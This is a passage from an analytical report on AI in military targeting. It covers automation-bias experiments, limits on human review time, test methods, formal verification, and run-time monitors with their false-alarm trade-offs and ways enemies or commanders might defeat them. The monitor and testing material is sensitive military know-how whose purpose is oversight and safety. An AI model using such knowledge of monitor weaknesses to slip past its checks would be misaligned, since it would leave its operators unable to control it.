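which equals 4% when *q* is one third. Below that share the opaque model endangers fewer civilians, and above it the interpretable one does. In practice nobody knows the 10% in advance, and an interpretable model may also do worse in new places. But its users have a better chance of working out where that will happen.

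### Wood's case: explanations serve engineers

Wood accepts that explanations are valuable, but mainly to the people who design and repair weapons. When a weapon operates without supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during an attack. A list of possible explanations written beforehand would have to cover every angle, temperature and type of lighting to be complete, and would then be too long to use.

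When a person does supervise the weapon, explanations have to be short enough to read in combat, so they leave out many of the factors behind an output. Fuller explanations take too long to read and may require an engineer's training to understand. Wood also fears that explainability could become a "check box" that makes a weapon seem safe to use. Armies might then assume that anyone who can read explanations can supervise any system, and cut training on particular systems.

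Wood instead proposes treating the person like the handler of a military dog. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasons, but a good handler can usually tell when it is about to misbehave. Wood can distinguish at least six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, which a stranger cannot do even with a written description. An animal psychologist may know more than Wood about why dogs behave as they do and still be worse at predicting what Buddy will do.

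*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) applies this to the whole life of a weapon. Wood argues that handlers should take part in training the system, see its mistakes, try to trick it and help with repairs after each deployment. Wood now gives explanations a somewhat larger role, since they could help a handler who already knows the system well. But they could also create a false sense of security, and Wood says that only research on real teams can show which effect is stronger.

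### How far the comparison with dogs and soldiers goes

Wood acknowledges that weapons differ from dogs in several ways. Networked weapons can repeat an error across a whole force, whereas one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. Dogs make mistakes because of fear or excitement, which a handler can learn to notice. There may be no comparable sign with a recognition model, since its confidence scores can stay high when it is wrong.

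A handler also gets to know one particular dog over several years. Developers can replace a weapon's recognition model overnight, and the operator's intuition would then apply to software that is no longer in use. Keeping each version longer would help, but would also delay fixes for known faults.

Distance is another difficulty. A dog's handler is usually close enough to see what the dog sees and call it back. Duck of Minerva's *Analogies in War* suggests that the marine mammals some navies train are a closer match for autonomous weapons, because they work out of their handlers' sight and adapt to changes without direction. Armed forces therefore already rely on opaque agents they cannot watch, but that does not mean they should let such an agent choose whom or what to attack.

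Defenders of opaque weapons point out that commanders trust soldiers, whose minds are also opaque. Commanders often give soldiers a goal and limits without prescribing the method. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes giving uncrewed vehicles similar orders, but notes that effective command requires mutual understanding, which is complicated with AI. A soldier told to destroy missile launchers knows what a farm is and why people would not want it bombed, while a recognition model has only learned to match images to labels.

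Soldiers can also answer questions. Boothby argues that people can identify, understand and learn from human errors, whereas with AI it may be impossible to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong. He has a fair point about speed, but he gives soldiers' explanations too much credit. Soldiers may misremember or have reasons to lie, and investigators cannot rerun a soldier's decision with the pipes hidden, as they can with a model.

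The most serious objection to relying on familiarity is that a weapon's track record is weak evidence of how it will perform in new conditions. A handler who has watched a weapon perform well in the desert has no experience of how it fails in a snowy town. Wood concedes that novel environments will always be a problem and that a good handler will know this. That is a reason to hold the weapon back, but it does not help a commander judge whether using it in a new environment would be safe enough.

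Wood does not measure how well handlers predict an AI system's errors. An armed force could test this by asking three groups to predict where a model would fail on new images: handlers who had trained with the model, engineers who had studied its explanations, and people who had only its test results. The images would show familiar terrain first, then terrain new to everyone. If the handlers did best on both, Wood's case would be much stronger. If they did best only on familiar terrain, the force would still need the engineers' findings before sending the weapon anywhere new.

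## Human supervision: whether people catch the machine's errors

A person who supervises a weapon may be able to catch its errors before they do harm. A decision-support system requires someone to approve each attack, while a supervised autonomous weapon attacks unless someone stops it. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes US Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI can do in seconds work that took hours or days. That speed may undermine human control over those decisions. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

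A person reviewing a machine's decision can catch an error only if they have time to check, information from another source, some reason to doubt the machine and the power to refuse. Suppose a drone labels a farm lorry carrying irrigation pipes a "missile launcher", and the reviewer sees only the label and the drone's picture. After an hour studying the picture, the reviewer might still not recognise the pipes, but they would learn what they were by calling someone who knows the farm.

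Even without AI, people can lack a reason to doubt a mistaken judgement. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Ranger platoon leader describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded.

A reviewer's power to refuse a machine's recommendation depends on the organisation as well as the software. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the way an armed force evaluates its staff determine whether staff treat judgement as a duty or as an obstacle. A reviewer whose commander counts approvals per day has a reason not to refuse.

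### How often people follow wrong advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on a military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries learned to tell their own side's aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

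Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that slight knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was right. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, when guessing would give 2.5.

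In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) asked 295 volunteers whether faces were real or computer-generated. Those given AI advice agreed with it on 76% of faces when it was right and 45% when it was wrong. In earlier research, people without advice were wrong about 33% of the time, so wrong advice added about 12 percentage points of error. Advice from a person had much the same effect, which suggests that people are open to advice in general, not only from machines.

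Wrong advice did far more damage in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images, each marked as containing enemies or civilians, for about two-thirds of a second each. They then had to remember the mark on one image and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its own answer, which was random, but it had told participants only that it could be wrong.

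When the robot contradicted them, participants reversed their answer 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% of the time in the second (423 people). In the second experiment, 65% of first answers were right, but after a contradiction only 41% of final answers were, which is worse than guessing. Participants could think for as long as they liked, but this helped little because they could not see the mark again.

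### How far volunteers stand in for trained crews

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a considerable difference between military cadets and ordinary people on the aircraft task. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated people from Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the comparison group. Before this study, Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect ordinary people to do the task differently from the personnel who would do it in practice.

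When the AI was wrong about one of the easier aircraft, cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8% of the time and the public an estimated 18%. The paper's headline rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' education may explain the difference but do not claim to have shown it. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public, when AI had become much more familiar.

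In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 Australian officer cadets as gunners protecting a patrol. In each clip of about 20 seconds, a stranger appeared with a weapon or a harmless object such as a phone. On-screen labels were right, wrong or absent, but this made no statistically significant difference to whether the cadets made the right decision about shooting. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. But unlike Holbrook's participants, these cadets could see the evidence for themselves, and the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong.

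Tiredness may weaken a crew's judgement of its own work before it affects the work itself. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) had 36 trained US service members search sonar images for threats on the seabed while staying awake for more than 24 hours. With software highlighting possible targets, their accuracy held steady, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. In real missions, the navy uses such confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. Nobody did the task tired without the software, so the study cannot show whether the software prevented a decline in accuracy.

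Professional training does not always stop people from following wrong advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians relied too much on a language model even when it was wrong. Results from untrained volunteers probably exaggerate how often a military crew would follow a wrong label, but they show a real tendency. The cadets' results may be too favourable, because nobody would die if they were wrong and no superior was waiting for their approval.

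### Explanations: more trust or better judgement?

A useful explanation should make people more likely to accept the system's correct advice and less likely to accept its wrong advice. If an explanation raises acceptance of correct advice from 70% to 85% and of wrong advice from 30% to 45%, people trust the system more but are no better at noticing its errors.

The largest military study of explanations is *Black Box Warfare*, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers, Shereshevsky, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system rather than from intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might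 die. More detailed information removed the difference.

People's greater willingness to approve strikes does not show that they got better at rejecting wrong recommendations, although the abstract describes the result as more thoughtful evaluation. If the system chose targets poorly, the extra approvals would kill more civilians.

Civilian research gives little reason to assume that explanations help people catch a machine's errors. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people used advice from an AI model to predict strangers' incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. Adding analyses written by a language model did not significantly change their accuracy or how often they followed wrong advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations sometimes led teams to defer blindly to the AI.

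### Time arithmetic for one team

Software can propose targets much faster than people can check them. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that identifies 100 targets a year with a system that could generate 50 a day. An American corps using Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. That leaves fewer people to notice mistakes.

Suppose that a team has five reviewers, who each spend eight hours a day checking targets. That gives them 2,400 minutes. A real check might involve finding recent images from another source, asking when someone last confirmed the intelligence and looking for civilians nearby. If it takes 60 minutes, the team can check 40 targets a day. With *n* proposals, *M* minutes available and *c* minutes per check, the share it can check is

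*M* / (*nc*), up to a maximum of 1.

At 50 proposals a day the share is 80%, and at 200 it is 20%. Suppose also that one proposal in five is wrong and a full check catches 90% of the wrong ones. The table shows the average number of wrong proposals that get through each day, depending on what happens to unchecked targets.

| Proposals a day | Wrong proposals | Wrong approvals if unchecked targets go ahead | Wrong approvals if unchecked targets wait |
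|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 10 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 40 | 32.8 | 0.8 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. The outcome depends on whether a target can go ahead without a check, so a force that wants supervision to work has to let the queue of unchecked targets grow. In practice, the team might instead spend 12 minutes on each of the 200 targets and catch fewer errors per check.

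The US military struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its attack on Iran in 2026, according to a Washington Post report quoted by Georgia Tech (2026). Spending an hour checking each target would take 125 reviewers, each working one eight-hour shift. But staff had probably prepared many of the targets in advance, so the time anyone spent on each cannot be worked out from the number of strikes.

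The evidence from Gaza is also unclear. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage that a reader quotes on Schneier on Security, mentions reports that Israeli operators approved targets from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected militants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting that operators had only seconds was likely wrong. Reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from software, according to the NZ Herald, so the leaders may not have known when to ask for a second source.

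Someone supervising autonomous weapons would often have far less time per target than Horowitz and Kahn's participants had for one aircraft. If one person oversees 20 drones and each selects a vehicle every two minutes, that person has six seconds per vehicle. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it, but in either case six seconds is too little time to obtain any new information.

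### Distrust of a sound system

People can also make the outcome worse by overruling a machine that is right. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

It is uncertain how common such distrust is. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets and the public both rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. That figure is probably too high, because it may count people who were right from the start as distrustful. Four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would produce about 524 rounds with advice. The paper counts 516, close to that total, so it apparently includes rounds in which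 the AI agreed with the cadet.

Other evidence suggests that distrust is common. *AI, Take the Wheel* cites a review that found under-reliance on AI more often than over-reliance. In its own question-answering experiment, people missed 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from the AI and were misled on 1.7%.

False alarms are one reason people ignore correct alerts. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which operators of a simulated drone complied less with alerts when many were false. In another experiment, mistakes about easy targets reduced people's trust even when the system handled difficult ones perfectly. In the report's first worked example, 29 of 48 alarms were false, so an analyst might soon start to dismiss the 19 real ones too.

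### Training and interface measures

Training on known failures is the most obvious remedy, but there is little evidence of how well it works. JUSTICE, a legal journal, describes simulations that teach commanders to recognise anomalies in a system's behaviour, and says the Israeli army also uses procedures that encourage critical use of the system, but it gives no results. The cadets' lower error rate may reflect their training, but they also differed from the public in other ways.

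Showing people how uncertain a machine's advice is can change their decisions. In an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, West Point cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when told their adviser had been extensively tested, and 4.6% when told it was still in testing. Although the researchers treat this as a sign of good judgement, which it would be in real life, the "tested" adviser was no more accurate, so the description misled the cadets. A recognition model's confidence score can mislead an operator in the same way when conditions are unfamiliar.

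Another measure is to make people decide before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook's participants did this, and most still gave way when the robot contradicted them. The experiments had no comparison group that saw the robot's answer first, so they cannot show whether deciding first helped. Deciding first might work better if the first judgement were binding. To illustrate with the 48 alarms, suppose an analyst judges each vehicle correctly 80% of the time.

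| Rule for disagreements | Lawful targets attacked | Other vehicles attacked |
|---|---|---|
| No analyst | 19 | 29 |
| Analyst gives way 58% of the time | 17 | 19 |
| No attack unless both agree | 15 | 6 |

The binding rule spares 13 more civilian vehicles than the advisory one and loses two more targets. The calculation assumes the analyst is equally good at recognising both kinds of vehicle. If the pipes on a lorry fool the analyst as easily as they fool the model, the analyst will catch fewer false alarms.

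Making the machine more accurate can make its supervisors less watchful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors through over-reliance when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If only one proposal in 1,000 is wrong, a team that receives 50 a day will see an error about once every 20 days. A force could keep reviewers alert and count how many errors they catch by mixing known false targets into the proposals, with safeguards against anyone attacking them.

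Even an alert reviewer sees only what the system presents. War on the Rocks warns that AI can narrow a commander's options before the commander knows there is a choice. If the software misses a child near a launcher, the launcher is still a correct target, and nothing on the screen gives the reviewer a reason to look for the child.

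## Testing before use and safeguards during use

A recognition model will make some errors that the person supervising it misses. Testers therefore have to find as many faults as they can before anyone uses the weapon, and other parts of the weapon have to limit the harm from the faults that remain.

A drone might search farmland for missile launchers and attack them without human approval. It carries a camera, a recognition model, flight software, an engagement rule and a warhead, and it may mistake a lorry loaded with irrigation pipes for a launcher. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes how to test such a system, from the first images to its years in service. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, explains why this testing is difficult.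 The guidebook is mostly advice. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that test policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely leave out leading practices.

### Data and model tests

Testers begin with the recognition model alone. The Department of Defense advises teams to keep a third set of labelled images, called validation data, in addition to the training and test data. Teams use it to choose settings that training does not adjust. A computer can label thousands of images in minutes, so testers can count errors for each type of vehicle and each district most quickly at this stage. CNAS wants officials to turn principles such as "equitability" into figures that testers can measure, and error rates by group would be one example.

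A single score can conceal a choice about which errors matter. One measure in the guidebook, called F1, combines correct alarms, false alarms and missed targets:

F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed).

In the earlier example of 1,000 vehicles, the low threshold gave 19 correct alarms, 29 false alarms and 1 missed target, so F1 is 38/68, or 0.56. The high threshold gave 14 correct alarms, 2 false alarms and 6 missed targets, so F1 is 28/36, or 0.78. F1 weights an attack on a farm lorry and a missed launcher equally, which few commanders would accept. CNAS warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with performance in operations, and it wants testers and operators to keep revising those measures together.

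Testing a model on images does not cover anything missing from those images or anything the rest of the drone does. Testers may not even know which parts of a weapon contain a trained model. Porter and colleagues report that when the Pentagon's AI centre asked programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although the centre had counted several hundred. CNAS calls this "hidden AI" and recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose how they built each part.

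### Simulation

Developers then connect the model to the flight software and fly the drone in a simulated world. This can reveal faults that tests on still images would not show. For example, the drone might lose sight of a launcher behind a barn and lock on to the first vehicle that comes out on the other side.

Simulation is also fast. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions to trillions of combinations of conditions. At 1,000 simulated runs a second, a billion runs would take less than 12 days, but a trillion would take about 32 years. Some decision software works properly only at normal speed, so simulating it loses much of the speed advantage.

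The main weakness of testing in simulation is the "reality gap", the difference between simulation and the real world. A simulated launcher may have cleaner edges than a real, muddy one, and a model that relies on those edges will score well in simulation but do worse in the field.

The X-62A, a modified American F-16 that AI software has flown, offers some evidence about the gap between simulation and flight. For a test of missile evasion, Lockheed Martin trained software on billions of simulated missions, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). The manager of an earlier programme at the research agency DARPA told Breaking Defense that flights had revealed no "major problems" but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". Neither report gives the size of any differences.

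Josh Wallin, who wrote the CNAS report, described a different kind of gap between simulation and flight in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. DARPA's dogfighting program easily beat a human pilot in simulation. When it flew a real aircraft, the safety pilots switched it off because of the novel manoeuvres that had excited its developers. The simulation may have represented the aircraft well enough, but it did not include a person in the cockpit who could end the test.

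### Hardware tests and live trials

In a bench test, engineers feed artificial scenes to a drone's real processor and check whether it responds in time. A drone that flies at 40 metres a second and takes 0.3 seconds to process a picture will move 12 metres before it reacts, which could matter when a launcher and a lorry are parked side by side. Engineers can also cut the satellite signal, corrupt the camera data or fill the memory to see whether the drone stops safely. A bench test does not show the effects of vibration, glare or dirt on the lens.

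Developers can find those effects cheaply by first putting the software in another aircraft. The Department of Defense suggests starting with an aircraft as simple as a foam hobby plane, then moving up to small military drones and then the X-62A. A foam plane costs little to replace after a crash, but it will not turn or shake exactly as the finished weapon does.

Live trials add real weather, light and vehicles, and the weapon usually carries no explosive. Testers can mix these with simulated elements, for example by flying a real drone over an empty range while software adds civilian traffic to its camera picture. This puts no drivers at risk, but the added traffic is still computer-generated and has the same reality gap.

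Live trials are too few to reveal rare faults, so testers need to learn as much as possible from each one. The guidebook recommends recording the drone's internal data throughout the flight. If the drone heads for the wrong vehicle, the record may show whether the camera blurred, the model mislabelled a vehicle or the tracking software switched to a neighbouring one. The guidebook acknowledges that tools for this are lacking and that such records may still not explain what a trained model did.

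DOT&E lists air defence, cyber and the electromagnetic spectrum among the areas where American test facilities have gaps, so a programme may struggle to test its drone against realistic jamming. CNAS thinks safety rules for tests should reflect the lower risk to life when nobody is on board, which could make testing more efficient. That argument is sound for a drone over an empty range, but much weaker if people live nearby.

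### Trials by troops

Developers know how their drone behaves and tend to avoid its weaknesses without noticing. Soldiers using it for the first time may set too large a search area, misread a warning or launch it in fog. US law therefore defines operational testing as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether "typical military users" could use the equipment in combat. ARLIS's *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at a University of Maryland laboratory, recommends testing the person and the machine as one system.

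Trials by troops still leave out many conditions of combat. Civilians are absent or played by actors, the enemy is another unit with a few days to prepare, and nobody is afraid of dying. Faults found at this stage are also expensive to correct. Wallin and CNAS therefore want soldiers to work with developers from the start.

Soldiers also find new uses for weapons after the trials. The Department of Defense gives the example of the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later learned to use it against moving vehicles, and they could watch the results and adjust their technique. If a commander sent the launcher-hunting drone to search a port, the drone could not judge whether it was fit for the task, so testers would have to examine the new use.

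### Monitoring in service

Some faults appear only after a system enters service. *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023) describes six American F-22 fighters whose navigation, fuel and some communication systems failed at the international date line during a Pacific crossing in February 2007. The software apparently could not handle the change of date. All six aircraft got back safely, and engineers soon fixed the fault.

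The Department of Defense accepts that autonomous systems often cannot be tested completely before deployment, partly because many of the worst failures are very rare. Its guidebook recommends logging performance in service and using "red teams", groups that try to make the fielded system fail.

Porter and colleagues propose introducing a system's abilities gradually, as hospitals do with newly qualified doctors. The drone would first serve only as a scout, recording which vehicles it would have attacked, while people made the actual decisions. Analysts could later compare these records with what the vehicles turned out to be. This could provide thousands of trials in real conditions without the drone firing a weapon.

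The method depends on finding out what each vehicle was, which may be impossible behind enemy lines. This also becomes harder once the drone starts attacking. A one-way drone loses its records on impact unless it transmits them first, and jamming may prevent that. As a result, the least data could be available for the attacks that most need investigation.

### Covering pairs of conditions

Testers can learn more from a small number of trials by choosing the conditions carefully. If they vary visibility, terrain and ground cover, with two settings for each, there are eight combinations, but four well-chosen trials can include every pairing of settings from two different conditions.

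| Trial | Visibility | Terrain | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Open | Dry |
| 2 | Clear | Woodland | Snow |
| 3 | Fog | Open | Snow |
| 4 | Fog | Woodland | Dry |

If the drone always fails when fog and snow occur together, testers will see it fail in trial 3. The reduction in trials grows quickly with the number of factors. The earlier example of ten factors with four levels each has 1,048,576 combinations but only 720 pairs of settings. Each trial covers 45 of those pairs, and 28 well-chosen trials cover them all.

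Pairwise testing works best when one or two conditions are enough to cause a failure. The four trials in the table would miss a fault that occurs only in fog, woodland and snow together. Testing every combination of three settings across the ten factors would take at least 64 trials.

Pairwise trials are good at exposing gross faults, but testers still need many repetitions to measure how often the drone fails under a given pair of conditions. In the set of 28 trials, each pair appears less than twice on average.

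### Searching simulations for failures

Suppose the drone mistakes the farm lorry for a launcher only when the pipes are long, the sun is low and the camera is behind the lorry. If 1 in 100,000 possible scenes meet all three conditions, 10,000 random simulated runs have about a 10% chance of including one.

A search program can do better by using the model's score as a guide. It starts with a scene in which the lorry scores 0.3 for "missile launcher" and lowers the sun slightly. If the score rises to 0.4, the program keeps the change and tries another. It may reach the attack threshold of 0.8 within a few hundred runs. The Department of Defense recommends this sort of automated search, especially to find conditions where a small change makes a large difference to the system's behaviour. Testers can then use their few live trials to check those conditions.

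A search that looks for failures in a simulator by following gradual rises in a score can miss them if the score jumps straight from 0.1 to 0.9. If the search finds 50 failures in 500 runs, that does not mean the weapon would fail 10% of the time in use, because the program was looking for failures. Some of the 50 may also be caused by peculiarities of the simulator, and only a live trial can show which.

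### Checking the simulation against reality

Simulated trials are evidence about the real drone only if the simulation resembles reality. The guidebook recommends running the same tests in simulation and on the real drone, then comparing the spread of the results as well as the average.

Suppose a simulation predicts that the drone will find 90% of launchers, and the drone finds the launcher in 18 of 20 live trials. The figures agree exactly, but this is weak support for the simulation, because with only 20 trials the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%.

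Testers should also compare the conditions in which simulated and live trials failed. If two simulated trials failed in fog and two live trials failed with the sun low behind the launcher, the totals match but the simulation models the causes of failure incorrectly. Twenty live trials in summer also do not validate the simulation's results for snow, however closely the simulated and live summer results agree.

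The Aviationist reports that during the missile evasion project, Lockheed Martin also tried software that compares an AI pilot's performance in the air with its performance in simulation. Every later flight could then serve as a further check. CNAS recommends that the Department of Defense provide shared, validated simulation tools so that programmes do not each have to build and check their own.

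### What formal verification can prove

Trials show how a system behaves in a sample of situations, while formal verification proves mathematically that a design follows a stated rule in every situation the design's description covers.

Suppose the drone's attack software depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether it is inside the permitted area, whether it is within the time limit, whether it has matched a target and whether a person armed it before launch. These facts can combine in 16 ways. A program called a model checker goes through every combination the drone can reach, and every route between them, to check whether the drone can attack outside the area or after the time limit.

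Suppose a programmer forgot to make the drone check the position again after a match. The model checker would find a sequence in which the drone matches a vehicle inside the area, follows it across the boundary and attacks. A thousand live trials might never include that sequence.

A proof about a weapon's behaviour is only as reliable as the description of the system it is based on. If the description assumes that a drone's position reading is always correct, the proof will still hold when jamming makes that reading wrong by two kilometres. The Department of Defense also warns that proofs can require too much computing for large systems and may not suit complex interactions with the physical world.

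Engineers cannot use formal verification to prove that the drone attacks only launchers. The proof would need an exact rule, in terms of pixels, for what a launcher looks like, and engineers who could write that rule would not need a trained model. For some networks, researchers can prove that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture will alter its label. This rules out one kind of deception for that picture, but it does not help with a picture of a different lorry. Formal verification is therefore most useful for the simple software that decides whether the drone may act on the recognition model's label.

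### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor checks conditions or behaviour during use and can stop or restrict the system. Some monitors check things that are easy to measure. The X-62A, for example, has "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that check more than 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range of operation, according to The Air Current.

Recognising an unfamiliar scene is harder. One method measures how far the scene is from the training data. Suppose the monitor describes each picture by two numbers, brightness and texture. In the training images brightness averages 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and texture averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A snowy field has a brightness of 0.9 and a texture of 0.25, so each number is three standard deviations from its average. The distance is

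√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2.

If both numbers follow bell curves and vary independently, only 5% of familiar scenes have a distance above 2.45. A monitor with that threshold would flag the snowy field and one familiar scene in 20. Real monitors use hundreds of numbers, usually taken from inside the recognition model, and have to account for correlations between them.

Another method uses the model's confidence and flags any scene in which no label scores highly. This fails when the model is confident and wrong. In the earlier example, raw numbers of 5, 2 and 1 gave the same score of 0.94 as −5, −8 and −9. A monitor can avoid this particular trap by combining the raw numbers before the model turns them into scores:

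ln(exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃)).

The result is about 5.1 for the familiar image and −4.9 for the one that fits no label well. But an unfamiliar image can also produce large raw numbers, and this monitor would then miss it.

Developers also have to decide what happens after an alert. Hodge and colleagues describe an update strategy that sets out what to do immediately, how to assess the alert and how to correct its cause. For the drone, the immediate action might be to skip the vehicle and continue searching, ask a person or abandon the mission. Engineers could then add the unfamiliar scenes to the training data.

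No single fallback suits every weapon. The X-62A can return control to a pilot, but a loitering munition low on fuel must come down somewhere, and a ship's defensive gun that holds its fire may let a missile through.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose the drone examines 1,000 scenes, of which 100 are unfamiliar. The monitor flags 90% of the unfamiliar scenes and 5% of the familiar ones. It therefore flags 135 scenes, 90 unfamiliar and 45 familiar, and misses 10 unfamiliar ones. If the model would have made a serious error in 30% of the unfamiliar scenes, the monitor might reduce those errors from 30 to 3. The reduction would be smaller if the scenes the monitor misses are also the ones in which the model is most likely to make a serious error.

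The effect of the 45 false alarms depends on the fallback rule. If the drone skips each flagged scene, it loses about 5% of its opportunities in familiar terrain. If any alarm sends it home and it examines 20 scenes on each flight, the chance of a flight without an alarm is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, even when all 20 scenes are familiar. The table adds invented figures for a more lenient and a stricter monitor. The last column is calculated as if alarms were independent.

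| Monitor | Unfamiliar scenes flagged | Familiar scenes flagged | Total flagged | Unfamiliar scenes that pass | Flights of 20 familiar scenes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70% | 1% | 79 | 30 | 82% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 135 | 10 | 36% |
| Strict | 98% | 20% | 278 | 2 | 1% |

If the monitor often blocks attacks and drones return with their warheads unused, a commander has a strong reason to choose the lenient setting or switch the monitor off. An enemy can also exploit the monitor by covering launchers with something unfamiliar enough that it blocks an attack on them.

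If half of the scenes in a new theatre of war were unfamiliar, the middle monitor would flag 475 of 1,000 scenes and miss 50 unfamiliar ones. The drone would lose much of its value, but the many alarms would at least warn the force that it was operating outside the conditions of its tests.

### Limits of place, time and target

Other safeguards work even if the system does not recognise that a situation is new. The commander can confine the drone to a ten-kilometre square for 30 minutes and permit it to attack only one type of target. Simple software then blocks any attack outside those limits, regardless of the recognition model's output. The Department of Defense calls such software a "wrapper" around the autonomous part.

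Restricting where and when the drone operates helps keep it within its operating envelope, because the commander can choose conditions that testers have examined. The time matters because a road that is empty at three in the morning may be full of farm traffic by eight. These restrictions also limit the harm the drone can do, since a drone confined to open sea cannot hit road traffic.

An area limit works only if the drone can track its own position. If a drone circling 500 metres inside the boundary loses its satellite signal, and the error in its estimated position then grows by up to one metre a second, it could be outside the boundary after about eight minutes. The software should disarm the warhead before then. Engineers can calculate and test such a rule fairly easily.

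A limit on the type of target is less dependable because it cannot correct a wrong label, such as "tank" for a tractor. A second sensor can help. A weapon that attacks only vehicles emitting a known military radar signal would spare a lorry full of pipes, but would also miss launchers that emit no such signal.

### Can a monitor recognise every kind of novelty?

Critics can object that a monitor detects only the kinds of novelty its developers anticipated, and the three forms of distribution shift described earlier support this objection. A monitor can detect a covariate shift, such as the first snowfall, because the images look different. But if it examines one image at a time, it cannot detect a concept shift, such as the capture of enemy tanks, or a label shift, such as the withdrawal of most enemy vehicles, because each image looks familiar.

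Monitoring many images together can help detect a change in the mix of objects that drones encounter. If the drones in an area normally report 20 launchers a day and suddenly report 2, someone should investigate. But a stray drone on its only flight has no earlier reports for comparison, and even a long record may not reveal that some of the tanks now belong to the other side.

A lorry carrying pipes is another difficult case, because the recognition model may mistake it for a launcher. If the lorry stands in good light on familiar ground and closely resembles the launchers in the training images, there is nothing unusual for the monitor to flag. A monitor that uses values from inside the recognition model may also repeat the model's mistake.

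Testing the monitor does not remove the objection, because testers can show it only the kinds of unfamiliar scenes they have thought of. A monitor that flags 90% of scenes with fog and snow might flag 20% of those with flooded roads.

Defenders can fairly reply that an imperfect monitor is still worth having. The middle monitor lets through 10 unfamiliar scenes instead of 100, and the limits on area and time still apply to those 10.

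According to a Department of Defense guidebook, certification requires weaker evidence when a system has a validated run-time assurance manager, the component that enforces its limits. This makes sense for limits on altitude or area, because engineers can measure these and prove much of the software correct. Weaker evidence is not justified for recognition errors, because nobody can show that a run-time monitor would catch them. The guidebook also describes defining the boundary of safe behaviour, and checking it in real time, as a significant challenge.

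### Systems built on language models

A language model can do a far wider range of tasks than a drone's recognition model, including summarising reports, planning a mission and writing code. An agent combines a language model with tools, a memory and software that lets it carry out a series of steps. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders. It is a decision-support system, but a commander might use it to choose where the drone searches.

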